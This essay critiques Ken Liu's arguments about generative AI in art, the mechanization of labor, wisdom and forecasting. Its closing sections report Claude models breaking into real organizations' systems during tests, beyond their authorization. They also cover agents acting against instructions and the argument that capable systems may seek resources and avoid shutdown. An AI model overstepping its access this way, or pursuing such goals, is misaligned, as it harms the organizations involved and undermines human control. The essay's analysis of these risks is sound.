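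Chiang's argument is stronger for prose. In Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he says that a filmmaker's budget determines what is possible, but a writer can manage with pencil and paper. He can't imagine a technology that would give writers more control over sentences, which are their medium. He puts generative AI's potential in creative writing at about the level of scanography, a niche art made with digital scanners. He also reminded Erickson that hypertext fiction excited people in the 1980s and 1990s but never transformed the novel. Liu relies on cases in which a technology did become a medium, and the cinematograph is the most favorable example he could have chosen.

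Chiang also objects to the word "tool". In Charlie Jane Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), he observes that AI's boosters call it just a tool, like a hammer, but also promise that it will transform the world in a way no hammer could. Liu avoids this contradiction by claiming that AI is more than a tool, but he then needs to give an example of the new kind of work, and his best one so far is the fictional Elli.

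### What blind readers prefer

Liu has also claimed that no novel written by AI has delighted readers, and that imitations by models trained on published work fail. The best evidence on imitation is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In the study, 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs competed with AI models at imitating 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

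Writers and models received the same twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate in up to 450 words. The 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. When judging style, they could also see the author's original.

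When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given only instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. General readers had no clear preference on style and already preferred the AI writing on quality.

The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. For each author, the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into that author's prose. They left the passages used in the contest out of the training.

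The experts reversed their verdict, now choosing the machine 74 percent of the time on style and 58 percent on quality. General readers chose it 80 and 70 percent of the time. The experts' 74 percent on style is about three wins to one, although the paper gives an odds ratio of 8.16 for those judgments. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the earlier machine excerpts and 3 percent of the new ones.

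Training a model to imitate one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, before any editing, while the MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information that copying a writer's voice is "no longer rare or expensive".

These results count heavily against Liu's remark that imitations look good only until one examines them. The expert readers examined the imitations alongside the original, and training on published books was enough to produce the winning model. But the contest did not test the decisions that matter most to his argument. Each model received a summary of what happened in the passage, so the original author had already chosen the events and discarded the alternatives, and the model only had to find the words. The winning model also beat other imitators rather than Han Kang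 herself, who did not take part.

The findings are harder to reconcile with Liu's view of which jobs are safe. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the density of clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of the first machine excerpts, and that this effect almost disappeared after the additional training. A model can evidently avoid clichés by imitating a writer who avoids them, though that is still some way from writing something new.

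Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a larger test, a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages. The margin is small, and people who choose to take a newspaper quiz are not a random sample.

None of these tests used a novel, so they cannot settle Liu's other claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested models from 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. They thought the models of the time could not sustain a plot over thousands of words unaided, but expected that to change. They also report that AI-generated books have become popular on Amazon's Kindle store. This is some evidence that readers enjoy them, so Liu's claim is easier to defend if "delighted" means the love readers have for a favorite novel.

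Chiang's argument is about readers who know that a machine wrote the text, but the judges in the MFA experiment did not know which passages were machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether the judges' preference would have been the same if the passages had been labeled. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which appears to draw on the same experiment, offers a hint from interviews with 21 of the writers. After learning that they had preferred machine-written passages, many said they no longer trusted their own taste, and some began to locate the value of writing in its process and intention, a view close to Chiang's.

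## What Liu thinks is dangerous about AI

In July 2025 DataCamp, a company that teaches data skills online, asked Liu about existential risk from AI. He called the threat plausible but saw a greater danger that people in power may come to rely on AI without telling anyone. He also wanted humans to align with one another before trying to align machines.

A judge who openly consults a language model can expect questions about what she asked it and why she accepted the answer. If she hides it, the person she sentences doesn't know to ask. A busy official relying on a plausible paragraph is enough to cause harm, even if the model doesn't seek power.

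Liu's point that people should align with one another before they align machines is partly about obedience. A system that does exactly what its owner wants will also obey a bad owner, so success in aligning machines could make some human conflicts worse. But people have always disagreed about what they want, so if aligning machines has to wait until they agree, it will never happen.

In an NPR interview, Connecticut Public's *Author Ken Liu on AI, reality, and the world we're building*, Liu doubted that AI would make life a hundred times better or worse. He said that it "amplifies our tendencies in both directions," and the tendency that worries him most is much older than computers.

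### Turning people into machines

Liu told ChinaTalk that the real danger is that "humans will start treating other humans as machines," rather than the usual fear that machines will replace people. He begins with the assembly line. A craftsman decides how to do each step of a job, but a worker on the line repeats one motion with as little variation as possible, because the next worker needs the same part every time.

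Offices later mechanized conversation too. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute interviews Liu and the novelist and historian Ada Palmer for the magazine Asterisk. Liu says that a customer service worker forty years ago was a respected professional. Employers then wrote scripts for the job and discouraged workers from departing from them. After that, he says, it was easy to "throw the human out and put in a language model." He calls the whole process the gradual mechanization of humans, and he blames the century of scripting more than the language model.

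The script covers feelings as well as facts. Sociologists call it emotional labor when an employer pays someone to display a feeling, such as a flight attendant's cheerfulness. Liu complains that call centers tell employees not to exercise human empathy, and a machine can also read the apology that an agent must read aloud. He sees a later stage of this in Silvia Park's novel "Luminous", where people have been used to robots doing emotional labor for so long that they consider robot children a suitable replacement for human ones.

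Liu thinks customers are also being put to work. Companies offer an AI agent to manage a person's email and calendar, and in return they get data they could not otherwise have collected. In his view, the customer has become the company's agent. This is a good joke and a fair warning about privacy, but it takes the argument too far, because a customer who dislikes the assistant can switch it off, while a call-center worker who dislikes the script may need the job to pay rent.

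The workers in "All That We See or Seem" have even less choice. A criminal called the Prince, who is behind the disappearance of the dream artist Elli, holds migrants in secret data farms and forces them to work. Liu drew on the scam compounds along the Thailand-Myanmar border, where traffickers hold people and make them defraud strangers online. The Prince defends himself by saying that every civilization worthy of the name has relied on slavery. Asked about this in Sampan's *Ken Liu ‘Prediction Is a Fool’s Game’*, Liu answered, "Modernity launders suffering," meaning that consumers benefit from such labor but are too far away to feel responsible for it.

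Liu expects AI to create new demand for forced labor. As bots fill the internet, platforms will look for ways to prove that their users are real, and human-made comments will become more valuable. Anyone running a manipulation campaign will then need people to write comments, and captives are the cheapest labor. Liu suspects someone is already using captives this way.

Liu's prediction depends on a premium for human work, which exists only if buyers can tell that work from a machine's. A detection program missed nearly all the excerpts from the models trained to imitate celebrated authors. If platforms can't detect machine writing more reliably from the text, they will have to verify the person instead, and a trafficker could still profit by forcing captives to pass the check while software wrote the comments. Liu's prediction would then come true in an even bleaker form, because the captives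 would be held only for their identities.

### What has happened in call centers

Liu's favorite example is one of the few that can be checked against employment figures. Call centers worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. In the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount fell from a year earlier only in the last eight.

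The comparison with other office work better supports Liu's argument. In middle-income countries, call-center employment followed the same trend as other administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has kept growing, whereas a general slump would have hurt both. The decline also began in high-income countries, where workers cost more to employ.

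Former agents seldom move up. Revelio Labs found that 10.8 percent of those in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Employers who train people to follow a script teach them few skills they can use in other jobs.

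The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that contact centers and related business services in the Philippines added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of nearly 4 percent, and now employ 1.68 million. The figures come from the industry, which has an interest in sounding healthy. Even if they are right, employment could still be falling globally, since a company can close a call center in Ohio, give the simple calls to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, even thinks that AI is fueling the growth of offshore call centers, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. By July, though, Ammachchi (2026) reported in *The Philippine Paradox* that the industry's revenue kept rising while its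 hiring slowed.

Punongbayan warns against reading too much into such totals. A firm can cut some positions while adding others, and it might have hired more people without AI. He also cites research in which AI assistance helped workers solve 15 percent more customer problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Liu could fairly ask whether the assistant does this by telling new agents what to say next. If so, they are still following a script, even if it is better than the ones managers wrote.

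There is also evidence that AI can make work less mechanical. In *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, Whitehead (2026) reports that outsourcing executives in South Africa say AI takes the routine calls and leaves their staff with harder problems that take longer to solve. This work may be more tiring, but it calls for the judgment that Liu says employers have spent decades removing. However, Punongbayan points out that recruits used to learn on the simple calls, and without those calls firms may run short of people who can handle the difficult ones.

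Headcounts are evidence only about the last step of Liu's argument, that machines replace the workers. A growing call center in which everyone reads from a screen would be just as bad by his standard, or worse, because more people would be living that way. Headcounts also don't show that scripting made the workers replaceable. Photography replaced the engravers even though they had no script. Scripting probably makes replacement quicker and cheaper, but a capable enough machine can replace workers whose jobs were never scripted.

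### Intelligent, but not wise

Liu is impatient with people who dismiss language models as powerful autocomplete. He told ChinaTalk that the description is technically true but meaningless, because one could also describe a human being as a compilation of statistical likelihoods. He considers a system that can pass the bar exam intelligent, but thinks it lacks consciousness and wisdom.

Liu's argument about wisdom comes from Daoism, a Chinese tradition based on two ancient books, the "Dao De Jing", attributed to Laozi, and the "Zhuangzi". Liu has published a translation of the "Dao De Jing", which opens by warning that a way that can be put into words is not the lasting way. He reads this as practical advice. When he started writing, he looked for the path to success, but after years of failure he decided that the only path is the one a writer leaves behind. He thinks successful people can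 describe their own paths accurately, but that their descriptions won't help anyone else.

Liu takes from Zhuangzi the idea that a reader of the sages has only their footprints. In the best-known version, a wheelwright sees a duke reading and tells him that the book holds the dregs of dead men. When the duke demands an explanation, the wheelwright says that if he strikes the chisel too gently it slips, and if he strikes too hard it bites and sticks. He knows the right force by feel but can't explain it even to his own son, so at seventy he is still making wheels. Liu concludes that a language model, which knows the world only through language, has all the footprints but has never seen the animal that made them.

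The premise is out of date. Developers now train models on images and sound as well as text, and let them practice by trial and error, for example by running a program and revising it when it fails. This is closer to how the wheelwright learned than to how the duke did. Liu could answer that a photograph is a footprint too, but so is the light that reaches a human eye, and he would need to say what people have besides footprints. His best answer is probably that they have bodies and lives that can go badly. Laozi's advice to attend to the belly and not the eye would support that answer, since a model has no body.

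If Liu is right that the models lack wisdom, that supports his fear of hidden reliance, because a president should not be secretly consulting a clever adviser with no judgment. It also supports his fear of existential risk, which he ranks lower. Liu groups consciousness with will, intention and desire when he lists what the models lack, but the argument for existential risk doesn't require any of these in his sense. A chess program, for example, will sacrifice its queen to trap a king without longing to win.

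Researchers who worry about losing control of AI base their argument on how it behaves. Training reinforces whatever behavior gets a task done. Money, access to computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any task, so a sufficiently capable system may pursue them as steps toward a goal that its makers thought harmless. This argument applies whether or not the system feels anything. The uploaded minds in Liu's stories go to war over human loyalties, but a machine could do as much damage without any. Liu does not claim otherwise, and he grants that the threat is plausible, but his remark that the models aren't conscious is no reason for readers to feel safer.

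### Steam cars and Frankenstein's creature

Liu distrusts forecasts of every kind, including those in science fiction. In *Why Science Fiction Can’t Predict the Future*, an essay for the magazine Reactor, Liu (2026) looks at American cars around 1900. About 40 percent ran on steam, 38 percent on electricity and 22 percent on gasoline. Steam was quiet and familiar, and plenty of mechanics could repair it. Electric cars started at once, and Thomas Edison was working on their batteries. Gasoline cars were loud and dirty, and the hand crank could injure the driver. A sensible investor would have picked steam or electricity.

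Historians have offered hundreds of reasons why gasoline won, among them cheap Texas oil, the electric starter, Henry Ford's determination and the failure of a large company that rented out electric cars. Liu finds all of these plausible, but he argues that once a technology pulls ahead, it attracts money and talent and improves faster, and people later mistake these results of winning for its causes. A novelist writing before the breakthrough can only guess which technology will win and build a world in which the guess seems natural.

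Liu says the metaphor is what lasts. He discusses French pictures from 1899 of life in the year 2000, including one of a woman holding the controls of a cleaning machine. The picture is wrong as a forecast of the robot vacuum, but Liu spends so much time rescuing his own from charging cords that he feels tethered to it too. In a footnote he adds that some new household robots are shells that exploited workers operate remotely. The woman at the controls has turned out to be a better prediction than the machine, and she fits his account of mechanization.

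Mary Shelley's "Frankenstein" is Liu's main example of a lasting metaphor. Her creature acquires language, morality and desire from the people and books around him, which Liu finds eerily like the training of a language model. Liu says people ask much the same questions about the creature as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now asks about alignment. He told NPR that the creature learned to speak by reading "Paradise Lost". In the novel, the creature learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family in a cottage and finds the poem afterward. He reads it as a true history, and it gives him ideas about what a creator owes his creation.

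The comparison to Shelley's Frankenstein is misleading about alignment in one respect. The creature becomes violent because his maker abandons him and everyone else recoils from him. He is lonely and wants revenge, so he has the inner life that Liu says language models lack. Readers who think of Shelley when they hear about alignment will watch for resentment and may miss a system that does harm while completing its task.

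Ada Palmer sees a more practical use for fiction, which is to test an invention by following the people it fails. The writer Paul Graham Raven quotes her on this in his blog post *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*. Her example is choosing public officials by lottery, which looks perfect until a storyteller shows someone corrupting it. Liu says he doesn't care whether artists will really use AI to guide an audience's dreams, but his portrayal of data farms tests an invention in the way Palmer describes.

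Liu ends the essay hopefully, saying that the future "won't be dystopian unless we build it that way." His example of early cars is good evidence that no particular future is inevitable. This matters politically because he thinks powerful people excuse their actions by calling the outcome inevitable. But uncertainty doesn't make a bad outcome less likely. Gasoline cars had the smallest share in 1900 and still became dominant, so futures that look unlikely are worth taking seriously.

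An observer in 1900 could have predicted that more traffic would mean more people run over, without knowing whether steam, electric or gasoline cars would sell best, because all three were heavy and fast. Similarly, if every leading AI design produces capable systems that nobody knows how to control reliably, the danger may not depend on which company or method wins.

"Unless we build it" is also less comforting than it sounds, because people could build a dystopia without choosing to. By Liu's own account, nobody set out to create the age of gasoline or modern surveillance, which people built by trading away a little privacy at a time for convenience. Liu does not always follow his rule against forecasting. He told ChinaTalk that once human-made content commands a premium, people will "inevitably" find ways to enslave others to produce it.

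### The case for putting loss of control first

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, would reverse Liu's ranking. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on September 23, 2026, he said that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against instructions in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. He added that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution, and that they say they are locked in a race.

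His strongest argument is that if people permanently lose control to machines, they also lose the means of correcting every other injustice, including the ones Liu cares about. Societies have banned child labor, shortened the working day and closed sweatshops, usually late and after much suffering, but they could do so because people were still in charge. On this view, preventing a permanent loss of control can deserve to come first even if that loss is less likely than other harms.

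Two weeks before the speech, Anthropic had published a detailed account of such behavior, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions, as is usual in such tests.

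The mistake explains how the models got out, but not everything they did next. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it still took unauthorized actions.

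These events count against Liu's view in one way. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the break-ins, and nobody was treating anyone as a machine. The models were carrying out an assignment, and the harm came from how they did it. So "align the humans first" would not have been enough, because the humans involved already agreed that the models should stay inside the test.

The four break-ins are weaker evidence for extinction. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, so Bengio's remarks about agents evading detection must rest on other incidents. The models also didn't resist being switched off or try to gain lasting power. A person could have prevented all four break-ins by checking a network setting. Bengio worries about the same recklessness in far more capable systems, but these cases can't show how likely that is.

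The dangers Liu describes have already hurt a great many people. If the ranking is about suffering today, forced labor in scam compounds easily outweighs a few intrusions during tests, but Bengio has the stronger case if it is about harm that could never be undone. Liu's remark about racing companies as agents of history also fits Bengio's complaint rather well, since humans have failed to align with each other when everyone calls a race dangerous and nobody leaves it.

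Anthropic's search for further cases raises both worries. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. That was too many for staff to read, so Anthropic had Claude review them, and it found nothing else as serious. Anthropic disclosed this, which answers Liu's objection to hidden reliance. But the people in charge still depended on a Claude model to learn what other Claude models had done, and its review is only as good as its alignment.
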